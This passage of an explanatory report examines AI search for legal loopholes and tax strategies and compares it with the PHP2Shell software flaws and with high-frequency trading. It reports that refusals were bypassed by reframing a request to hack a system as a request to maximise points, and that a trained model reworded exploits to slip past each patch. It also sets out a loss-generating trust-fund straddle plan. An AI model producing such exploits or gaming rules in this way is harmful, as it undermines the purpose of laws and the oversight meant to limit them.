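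- They moved patients to a slightly changed product before the generic arrived. Congress has considered bills against this but hasn't passed one.

Liu and colleagues treat the last of these as novel because no statute has closed the loophole. But lawyers had been writing about all three practices for years before 2025, so the model could have read about them too.

The fictional settings are better evidence that the model wasn't just remembering. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) rewrote each invented setting as something like a magic academy or an interstellar alliance, but left the rules and loopholes unchanged. Plain sampling recovered 60.6% of the patches in these versions, compared with 44.15% in the realistic ones, so the model didn't need to recognise a particular law. It could still have recognised the type of loophole, because the planted loopholes came in ten standard types that people have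 long used, such as splitting one applicant into several or staying just below a threshold.

A fairer test would use only loopholes that nobody had written about before the model's training ended. No such collection seems to exist, but a few new discoveries nearly meet that standard.

### A new tax strategy

The 36 American tax strategies described earlier make up a dataset called Shelter Check. For each strategy, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave a model the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert graded the plans from 0 to 3. The expert gave full marks to plans that worked legally, met the goal and made basic commercial sense, even if they looked nothing like the known strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) got full marks for 11 of its 36 plans, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) for 7.

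The known strategies came from public sources that both models had probably seen in training. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memory can't have helped much, because a model that remembered the strategies could have repeated them and scored far better. The argument is reasonable, but the public descriptions left out so many details that a model could have remembered them perfectly and still failed.

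The researchers had also done much of the search themselves, by picking out the provisions that belong together and cutting long documents down to the relevant parts. This was probably the hardest part of the work, since the US Code contains more than a billion pairs of sections. The results are therefore only weak evidence about whether either model could have found the same strategies starting from the whole tax code.

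One of o1-preview's successful plans appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank invests for several clients. Each client reports a share of the fund's gains and losses. The fund makes two opposite bets, together called a straddle, so that one gains whatever the other loses. For example, the taxpayer might own 90% of the fund, and each bet might gain or lose $100,000:

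1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or $90,000.
2. The other clients put more money into the fund, until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, but in a new accounting period, the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer reports 10% of the gain, or $10,000.

The two bets cancel out, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80,000 to set against other income. Congress restricted straddles because people were claiming the loss in one year and putting off the gain. The plan avoids the restriction by closing both bets in the same year.

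In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) describe a tax strategy that o1-preview generated. They recall predicting three years earlier that AI would be able to generate strategies from the text of tax law alone. They searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for the strategy and found no record of it, but advisers guard their plans closely, so somebody may already have used it in private. The prompt was based on a known strategy that also involved common trust funds and straddles, so o1-preview had to find a new way to combine ingredients it had been given, much as human tax planners do.

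Nobody has tested the plan in court. The other clients end up with an extra $80,000 of taxable gain, so they would probably need to be people who pay little or no tax. A judge might also apply the economic substance doctrine, which defeated Liberty Global, because two bets that cancel out have no obvious purpose except saving tax. The expert's grade means the plan works under the legal texts in the prompt, which is a lower standard than winning a case.

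### Void rules in Germany

In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to search German regulations, which the government makes under powers granted by parliament. The German constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory power behind it. Any provision that the cited power doesn't cover is void. Ringe and Folkerts report a substantial number of flaws in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. They published only a selection of flaws whose use they thought would do no serious harm.

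One of the cases involves an expert council that advises the labour ministry on which occupational diseases to recognise. In July 2026 the government amended a regulation to make the council's working papers confidential, even after the council has finished its discussions. The power to make rules about the council's organisation is in section 9(1a) of the relevant statute, but the amending regulation cites section 9(1), which gives the government the power to list diseases. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, and a worker or employer in a dispute over a disease might be able to obtain the papers.

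A court might accept the government's citation of subsection 1 as close enough, because section 9(1a) requires the government to settle the council's organisation "in the regulation under subsection 1". If the rule did fail, another law might still keep the papers secret, and the government could reissue the rule with the right citation. A flaw that is this easy to fix and does so little damage does not meet Sadler and Sherburn's definition of a legal zero-day.

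The case does show that AI search is likely to do well on narrow, repetitive tasks. For each provision, the model has to identify the legal power required and check whether the regulation cites that power. A lawyer can confirm a hit by reading a few paragraphs. People seldom do this because there are so many regulations and checking most of them would gain them little. Ringe and Folkerts reported the mistake in October 2026, less than four months after the government made it, whereas the flaw in Yellowstone's court district went unnoticed for over a century. Schneier thinks this kind of search is still at an early stage but definitely coming.

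### How often do models miss a flaw?

Ringe and Folkerts could count any flaw their models found. Sadler and Sherburn tested the harder task of finding one particular flaw, to see whether models could discover legal zero-days like the one that unseated dual citizens in Australia's parliament. Lawyers wrote each puzzle by making a small, plausible change to real legislation so that something important no longer worked. Each puzzle took them between 3 and 10 hours. In one, slightly narrower definitions meant that the law no longer covered conduct it should have prohibited. Even a lawyer who knew the legislation might have missed the change, because the new definitions looked ordinary.

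The models received the original law and the altered version, and had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered. Each model attempted all nine puzzles, drawn from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, 10 or 30 times each. The number of finds and the cost per find in the table were calculated from the published success rates and total costs. Sadler and Sherburn recorded no cost for the two Gemini models.

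| Model | Version | Attempts | Flaws found | Success rate | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 90 | 9 | 10.0% | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 90 | 6 | 6.7% | $4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 270 | 14 | 5.2% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 270 | 9 | 3.3% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | $47 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 270 | 5 | 1.9% | $4 |

The 2026 version of the study, in the journal *AI and Ethics*, reports the same ceiling of 10%. According to Diakopoulos, four of the nine puzzles were never solved, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. With so few puzzles, the ranking of the models means very little.

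The test was easier than real life in that the lawyers had shortened the legislation to fit the models' limits, and the models were told to look for a serious flaw. But it was also harder, because each puzzle had only one correct answer, so a model got no credit for finding a genuine flaw elsewhere in the same law. The models also had no internet access, and Diakopoulos expects they would do much better with it.

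The figure of a few dollars per flaw leaves out the cost of checking the answers. Of o3's 90 answers, 6 were correct and 84 missed the planted flaw. If a lawyer charged $400 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each answer, the checking would cost $9,000, or $1,500 per flaw found. That is several hundred times the cost of the search. Automating the checking could save most of that money.

### Can a machine tell which exploits work?

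Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this by replacing one step in each of their 36 strategies with another that made the strategy fail. They then asked four models whether each version was at least viable, meaning that it had a reasonable basis in the law. An expert would have rejected every altered version.

| Model | Version | Working strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|
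| o3 | April 2025 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The models accepted nearly all the strategies that work, but they also accepted many that don't, often by assuming extra facts that would make a broken strategy work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues rewrote the broken steps to rule out these assumptions until the first three models stopped calling any of the broken strategies legally correct. Those three models' perfect scores on legal correctness therefore aren't evidence of ability. Even after the rewriting, the models still judged many of the broken strategies viable, which is a looser standard.

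Even a poor checker can save money. If an expert needs three hours at $1,000 an hour to assess a plan, assessing all 36 of o1-preview's plans costs $108,000, or about $9,800 for each of the 11 that work. If o3 screened the plans first and made mistakes at the rates in the table, it would pass about 19 plans, of which nearly 11 would work, and the cost per working plan would fall to about $5,300. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the screener, it would be about $6,900.

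These savings are probably overestimated, because the models did worse when they graded plans written by other models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the expert's ranking and 0 means none, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30. Claude never gave a plan the lowest grade, and it graded half of the plans more generously than the expert did.

AI systems were therefore better at generating exploits than at checking them in 2024 and 2025. One likely reason is that someone looking for an exploit needs only one good plan, while a checker has to judge every step of every plan correctly. A broken strategy also looks almost identical to a working one. In the earlier cost model, AI had reduced the cost of finding an exploit (F) much more than the cost of checking it (V).

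SocioHack has a similar weakness, because AI judges produced most of its results. Gemini 3 Flash decided whether each plan matched a real patch. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the annotators at first agreed with each other on only 83. The simulator was less dependable, with both annotators accepting its interpretation of the plan in 74% of the cases where it had recorded at least one action.

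A match also means only that somebody once closed the loophole, not that the plan would have succeeded. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues counted as novel the 12.8% of plans for the real rules that matched no patch. Some of these may be real discoveries and others nonsense. An AI judge rated their feasibility, but no lawyer checked them. Liu and colleagues accept that experts would have to check such a plan before anyone acted on it, and they present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. They did not test the leading commercial models or AI agents that can use tools.

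### Are newer models better at checking?

Models from late 2026 do well on general tests of legal reasoning. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers a wide range of legal tasks, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on October 13 with 88.56%. Legal research questions are harder for them. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* counts an answer as correct only if it satisfies every item on a marking list, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 55.77%. Claude Fable 5.1 and two others were within half a point.

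The lists have about nine items on average. A model that got each item right 94% of the time would score about 56% if its mistakes were independent, so these answers may contain few errors. But one error can be enough to ruin an exploit. The legal analysis of a Shelter Check strategy has about five steps, and a model with the same accuracy on each step would make a mistake in roughly 28% of its analyses. That would still be a big improvement on o1-preview, since 69% of its plans fell short of full marks. The comparison is loose because answering a question differs from inventing a strategy.

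Newer models also still invent legal sources. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of made-up citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from the middle of 2024. In an earlier test, commercial research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false answers to 17% to 33% of queries. A second program can catch made-up citations fairly easily by looking them up. Predicting whether a judge will accept a real source as support for a new argument is harder, and better models may not remove that uncertainty.

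The Shelter Check tests would be easy to repeat on current models, because the strategies and the broken versions already exist. If a model from late 2026 rejected nearly all the broken strategies, the gap between finding strategies and checking them would have narrowed a lot. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have kept 31 of the 36 strategies private, partly so that future models can't learn them in training.

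### Do safeguards, penalties or patches stop the search?

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this does little to prevent a search for loopholes. When Liu and colleagues told the untrained model to hack a system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked it to earn as many points as possible under the same rules, it almost never refused, and it produced similar exploits. A user could therefore get an exploit without asking for one, which is the accidental case that worries Schneier.

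The trained model was also poor at recognising its own exploits, flagging only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative when asked to review its plans. It did better when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, and tended to miss exploits that relied on vague procedures or on the interaction between institutions. It often failed to recognise that a plan defeated the purpose of the rules, whereas the models in Shelter Check couldn't determine whether a strategy worked.

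Liu and colleagues then varied the penalties in the games from zero to 20 times the normal level. Higher penalties delayed the first successful exploit but made little difference to the share of patches the model eventually recovered. The model had no money to lose, and its reward depended on how a plan's score ranked against those of other plans, not on the score itself. If all six plans in a round lost points, the one that lost the least still got the highest reward for rank. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can keep finding exploits when the penalties are heavy, but not whether those penalties would deter people from using them.

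Changes to the training method didn't help much either. In three of the highest-stakes settings, including tax and bankruptcy, the most effective change reduced the share of recovered patches from 70% to 57% by making the model's plans less varied.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings based on real rules. The model found 65 distinct loopholes in the airline rules, 64 in the drug patent rules, 46 in the rules for US government purchasing, 32 in credit card terms and 12 in the salary cap for American basketball teams. It was still finding new loopholes near the end of training, so large rulebooks may contain many more exploits than people have used.

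However, the best exploits mostly came early. The airline score peaked in the opening round and the credit card score almost immediately afterwards, though the government purchasing score peaked halfway through. In the final round, the accumulated patches blocked every plan in four of the five settings. If real rules behaved the same way, patching would leave many minor exploits that were increasingly hard to find.

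The counts of loopholes are probably too high, because many of the later plans reused an old mechanism in new words. The patches, written by an AI system, often banned the wording of a plan without closing the gap in the rule. In the drug patent and credit card settings, the model reworded the same exploit to get around each patch. An experienced drafter, or a judge who could ask what the rule was for, might have stopped several of these exploits at once.

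## What happened when finding software flaws became cheap?

AI made software flaws easy to find before it did the same for legal flaws, so software offers an early look at what happens when searching suddenly becomes easier. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems found many serious software flaws, some more than ten years old. Software maintainers received more reports than they could check, and one discovery led governments and banks to take websites offline. The mass break-in that many experts feared had not happened by late October 2026.

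### What did a flaw cost before AI?

Security researchers used to find flaws by reading code or by running fuzzers, programs that feed another program random inputs until it crashes. Companies also hired auditors, and many paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws privately. According to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Buyers who wanted to use a flaw paid more. In 2019 Zerodium, which bought flaws and resold them to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything.

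Neither price measures the cost of the search. A bounty has to make up for the weeks in which a researcher finds nothing, and Zerodium was also paying for secrecy and a reliable tool. Like KPMG's fees, its price depended on what the exploit was worth to the buyer.

Automated search for software flaws is older than language models. In 2016 DARPA held the first hacking tournament between machines only, and a system called Mayhem won (DARPA, 2016). Progress became much faster once machines could read code as well as run it.

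### How good did automated search become?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew how many there were to find. The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024), and the counts for the final come from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

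| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The percentages for the final assume 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70, which lowers the share found to 77%.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but it counted every successful submission as a task, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The seven finalists spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and found 72 different flaws, including the real ones. That works out to about $5,000 per flaw, including the work on patches. DARPA later offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonus prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. They had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out all the money, each flaw cost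 it about $17,000, which is well within the old range of bounties but also paid for repairs.

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first unknown flaw in real software by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In July 2025 the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a popular database engine, that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attack.

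By 2026 a general-purpose model could do similar work with little preparation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code got 16 sets of fixes from Claude Opus 5.5 with a couple of short prompts. Attackers were using AI too. In May, Google traced a previously unknown exploit to AI, and its chief threat analyst told Axios that there were probably many more. Nobody can count those, so the publicly available numbers mostly come from searches by people who meant to report what they found.

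### Who checks all the reports?

Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second in DARPA's final, reported that its system was more than 90% accurate. The contest rewarded accuracy, and a system could prove a flaw existed by supplying an input that triggered it. Outside the contest, anyone can report a flaw without proving it exists.

A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the group published 15 vulnerabilities between July 1 and October 14. It closed 106 other reports, about seven for every published vulnerability, because they didn't describe a vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. The share of false reports must be lower than this ratio suggests, because a duplicate can describe a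 genuine flaw. The figures also include some reports that people wrote without AI.

According to Daubois, ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. If each report takes four hours, the team would have spent 60 hours on the 15 published flaws and 424 hours on the other reports. The team still had a backlog in October, and some projects that relied on the code-hosting site GitHub to review their security notices were waiting weeks.

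Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, explains that many of the closed reports describe weaknesses that don't count as vulnerabilities but are still worth fixing, and that the PHP Foundation hired a developer temporarily to work through them. The security team uses AI to spot duplicate reports and check whether flaws are as serious as claimed, but a person still tries to reproduce each flaw and makes the final decision.

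### The PHP emergency

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems it revealed, a developer noticed signs of a deeper flaw in how PHP handles memory. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every possible repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose one, delaying the fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

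On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with the help of AI, reported a way to use the flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same flaw that day. The PHP Foundation made the repair its top priority and released patches on October 21, 71 days later. By then the researchers had also found a second, related flaw. Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

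Someone had therefore found the first flaw two years before the emergency. In the cost model, the work of finding it (F) was already done in 2024, and AI-assisted researchers mainly reduced V, the work of establishing that it was usable. The case suggests that statutory defects that lawyers know about but consider harmless may also turn out to be exploitable. So far, though, AI has been worse at checking legal exploits than at finding them.

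The PHP Foundation published a day earlier than planned because rumours had spread and Calif had accidentally posted a video of its attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release. Banks in Japan also took services down. By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials told The Next Web that they knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

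The same was broadly true four days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation as of October 26. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all against decoy servers set up to be easy targets. In Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (2026), experts said most published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

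More serious reports came within days. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), dated October 29, one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign against firewalls that took place mostly on October 23 and 24. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 that suited their method, and broke into 24. They had to adapt their attack to one type of firewall, so the cost of carrying out an attack (C) protected most potential victims even after the flaw was widely known.

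In December, Irei (2026) asked in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of break-ins doesn't settle this, because many owners had patched or disconnected their servers. To find out how much the rush helped, researchers would need to compare equally vulnerable servers that were patched on different days.

The patches also had limits. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive one, partly because so many run versions that PHP no longer supports. On November 19 PHP repaired seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them resulted from an incomplete October repair. Repair can go more smoothly. When WordPress, which runs on PHP, fixed a critical flaw of its own on July 17, it sent the patch to affected sites as a forced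 automatic update, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

### Can defenders prove that software is safe?

A test shows only that a program works for the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that it works for every input of a given kind, and a second program checks each step of the proof. For example, a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take more than 500,000 years, but a proof can cover them in a few pages.

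These proofs used to take too much expert work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

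The 123 libraries can still have flaws. One proof, for instance, shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of error. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification, point out that a proof is only as good as its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. They expect writing the specification to become the hard part as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

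This would be harder still for a statute. Suppose a legislature wanted a proof that no company could pay less than 15% tax on its economic profit. Someone would have to define economic profit precisely enough for a computer, and that definition would be another legal rule in which companies would look for loopholes. Proofs might help with narrower properties, such as whether two provisions ever require contradictory things, or whether a benefit formula can produce a negative payment.

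### Where is law safer than software?

A vulnerable server carries out an attacker's commands because it runs its code exactly as written, but a judge can refuse to apply a legal rule that literally, as one did in Liberty Global's case.

A legal exploit is also much harder to test than a software exploit. An attacker can download PHP and try an attack thousands of times in private, at no risk, until it works. A taxpayer can ask an AI system to play the judge, but the real judge may disagree. Some tax authorities will rule on a plan in advance, but the taxpayer then has to reveal it. Liberty Global waited more than seven years for the appeals court's decision. Few small businesses would take a risk that lasts so long, so easier search should produce many legal exploits that nobody dares to use.

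People who use legal exploits also have to identify themselves. A taxpayer, for example, signs a return. The tax authority still has to notice the exploit, but it knows who used it. The attempts on PHP, by contrast, came from more than 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, and Dream had to infer the attackers' nationality from clues such as their language and tools.

A legal patch has two advantages over a software patch. It applies to everyone from its start date, whereas a server stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. A legislature can also backdate a legal patch, as Congress did with the grain glitch, and a court can order a taxpayer to pay the tax owed, with interest. A software patch, by contrast, cannot recall data that an attacker has already copied.

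### Where is law more exposed?

The lack of a reliable test also makes repairing the law harder. A PHP developer can run a reported attack to see whether it works, then install a patch and run it again, but a tax official who receives a report of a loophole has only an argument to assess. PHP's team dealt with 121 reports between July and October. At nine hours each, the minimum in the Shelter Check study, that many reports would take one official 27 weeks. If the same proportion were sound, the official would confirm 15 loopholes.

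Tax law then takes much longer to repair. The PHP patches took 71 days once the work became urgent, while Congress's repairs to the 2017 tax act took anywhere from three months to more than seven years. For the first two years, though, PHP's response looked a lot like Congress's. The people responsible knew about the problem, disagreed about the side effects of each repair and did nothing decisive until somebody demonstrated the damage. In tax law, that demonstration might be a billion dollars of missing revenue.

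Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, which keeps most companies from doing it. Exploiting a flaw in a legal rule is at least arguably lawful. A listed company can do it openly, and its shareholders may complain if it doesn't. A flaw in a legal rule could therefore attract far more users than an equally good flaw in software.

The biggest difference may be what people do with the flaws they find. Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz all reported their findings to PHP privately, which gave the developers ten weeks to prepare. Bounties, reputation and professional custom encourage researchers to do this. Tax authorities rarely offer anything similar. The IRS pays informants a share of the unpaid tax it recovers, but an exploit that works leaves no tax unpaid, so the informant would get nothing. A tax adviser who finds such an exploit can earn more by selling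 it to clients.

### What can the software record predict?

Software is a good guide to how exploits are found and reported, before anyone has to judge them. If AI search spreads through law as it has through software, officials should expect far more reports than they can check. Many will be wrong, but some will identify old flaws that matter. Separate searchers will also find the same flaws. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw, which was over ten years old, on the same day, though this was less of a coincidence than it sounds because Calif was working under a programme that OpenAI ran. If competing tax firms search the same statute with similar models, none of them will keep an exploit to itself for long, and clients will probably pay less for it.

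Software is a poor guide to how much damage would follow if flaws in legal rules became easy to find. Whether an attack on PHP worked depended on things like the server's settings, which have no equivalent in tax law. The damage from a legal exploit depends on judges, audits and how many people are willing to use it, none of which the software record covers. The lack of a mass attack on PHP is not very reassuring either, because the first people to show how to use the flaw wanted to fix it. If a tax promoter were the first to work out how to use a flaw in tax law, the first public sign might be a fall in revenue.

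Rules that computers apply should follow the software pattern most closely, because people can test them. An importer who isn't sure which tariff code fits a product can declare a small shipment under the code with the lower duty and see whether the customs system accepts it. Customs officers may reject the code in a later audit, but until then the importer can keep using it.

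## What happened when traders automated the search for gaps in market rules?

Traders have used software to find and exploit profitable gaps in stock market rules since the late 1980s, so there is a long record of the effects. The rules have mostly withstood this. Fast traders collect billions of dollars a year at other investors' expense, but the cost per trade is tiny, and exchanges have kept most of the rules that make these profits possible.

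### How a stale quote makes money

A stock exchange is a market where people trade shares under detailed rules. A quote is a public offer to trade at a stated price. A dealer might offer to buy a share for $19.75 and sell it for $20, and the difference, called the spread, pays the dealer for the risk. The exchange keeps all open offers in an order book. Its computer matches each new order with the best price available and, if several offers have the same price, with the oldest. Latency is the delay before a trader's message reaches the exchange.

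When news changes what a share is worth, a dealer's quote is out of date, or stale, until the dealer changes it. The first trader to act on the quote before then can trade at the old price. Dealers have to honour their quotes because investors couldn't rely on them otherwise, so a rule that protects investors also rewards the fastest trader.

### The SOES bandits

In 1984 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq market, created the Small Order Execution System (SOES). SOES automatically carried out small investors' orders at the best quoted price. During the 1987 crash, many dealers withdrew from SOES and small investors couldn't reach them by phone, so in 1988 the NASD made participation compulsory for dealers in Nasdaq's larger stocks.

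A few firms soon realised they could profit from this, according to GAO's *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors. The firms gave day traders software that spotted stale quotes. If one dealer was still selling at $20 after the others had started buying at $20.25, a day trader could buy 1,000 shares from the first and sell them to another for a $250 profit. By September 1995, day traders accounted for about 83% of the shares traded on SOES. Dealers called the day traders "SOES bandits", while the firms said these traders were small investors too.

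The NASD kept patching the rules. In 1988 it banned traders from splitting large orders into small ones, and then barred "professional" accounts, including any that made five or more day trades on SOES in a day. It widened that definition in 1991. Day trader William Timpinaro and others sued, and in 1993 a federal appeals court found the definition unconstitutionally vague. The NASD withdrew it and instead cut the maximum order from 1,000 shares to 500. It also twice proposed replacing SOES with a system that would let dealers decline orders, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved neither proposal. By 1996 the SEC had found that dealers were following a pricing convention that raised customers' costs, which made it harder to blame the bandits for wide spreads.

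SOES's share of Nasdaq trading fell from 7.7% in January 1997 to 4.6% about a year later. By then dealers had automated the monitoring of their own quotes, new rules had narrowed spreads, and day traders had started using other electronic networks. GAO couldn't separate the effects of these changes, but the attempts to define these day traders and exclude them from SOES had failed.

It is also unclear how much harm the bandits did. *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading* (Foucault, Röell and Sandås, 1999) found no evidence of wider spreads in stocks with more SOES activity, although its model predicted them. *The trading profits of SOES bandits* (Harris and Schultz, 1998) found that the bandits made money despite having less information than the dealers. They earned little per trade but made dozens or hundreds of trades a week. Harris and Schultz think the bandits traded better than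 the dealers' employees because they kept their own profits and bore their own losses.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Once dealers had automated too, a stale quote started a race between computers. The dealer's computer tries to cancel the quote while other firms' computers try to trade against it, which economists call latency arbitrage. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm wins even if they all see the news at the same moment.

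Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. This one type of trade was worth about $75 million a year. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that a typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds at the start of the period studied and 7 milliseconds by the end, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Firms were spending heavily on speed, including a $300 million cable between the two cities, to capture profits that another firm would otherwise have made.

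Researchers couldn't see most races because order book data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange on 43 trading days in 2015. These messages reveal a race through at least one success and one failure, such as a request to cancel that arrives too late.

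They found that:

- A typical stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second.
- Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these stocks.
- The average race was worth about £2, and six firms won 82% of them.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (0.0042%) of the value of all trading, or 42p per £10,000 traded. Few households would notice that, but it adds up for large investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading against other people's quotes by 17%. Extrapolating from nine weeks on one exchange, they estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

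A narrower American study, Bartlett and McCrary (2023), found much smaller profits. It looked at what fast firms made from traders who relied on the slower public price feed. Gross profits were $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trades, or about 0.04 basis points. The two studies can both be right, because the American one leaves out most kinds of race, including those between futures and shares.

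### The order protection rule

In 2005 the SEC adopted the order protection rule (Rule 611) to make sure investors got the best price on any exchange. Katten's *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule* explains that nobody may buy above the lowest displayed offer, or sell below the highest displayed bid, without first trading against those better quotes. If one exchange offers a share at $20.01 and another at $20.02, a buyer has to take the $20.01 shares first.

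The rule made new exchanges worth starting, because even a tiny exchange attracts orders whenever it displays the best price, so brokers have to connect to it. Schmerken (2026), in *SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate*, reports that many industry commenters blame the rule for spreading trading across too many venues. The United States had 17 stock exchanges by October 2026, and a quote can go stale on any of them.

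Traders and exchanges also designed orders around the SEC's rules. A companion rule discouraged an exchange from displaying a bid equal to another exchange's offer, so exchanges moved such bids to a lower price. The exchange operator Direct Edge offered an order called "Hide Not Slide", which stayed hidden at the higher price and went to the front of the queue once the exchange could display it there. In 2015 Direct Edge paid $14 million to settle SEC charges that it had fully explained its order types only to some customers, including fast trading firms. The SEC didn't say that the order itself was illegal.

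The SEC held a public discussion of the order protection rule in September 2025 and voted unanimously on June 11, 2026, to propose abolishing it. In the announcement (SEC, 2026), chairman Paul Atkins blamed the rule for "unintended consequences" that had held back the growth of markets. Brokers would still have a general duty to seek the best deal for their customers, according to Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026), so the change would replace a precise rule with a vaguer one.

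Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wants to keep the rule. *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the firm warned repeal could hurt small investors and draw their orders away from public exchanges. According to CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026), Citadel also estimates that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, and suggests protecting only the quotes of exchanges with enough trading. The SEC had not made a final decision by October, when *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported that a senior official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

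### Slowing the race down

Some exchanges have tried to make speed less valuable. IEX, which became a stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Its own computer receives price changes from other exchanges without that delay and can adjust some of its customers' orders before a fast trader can trade against them.

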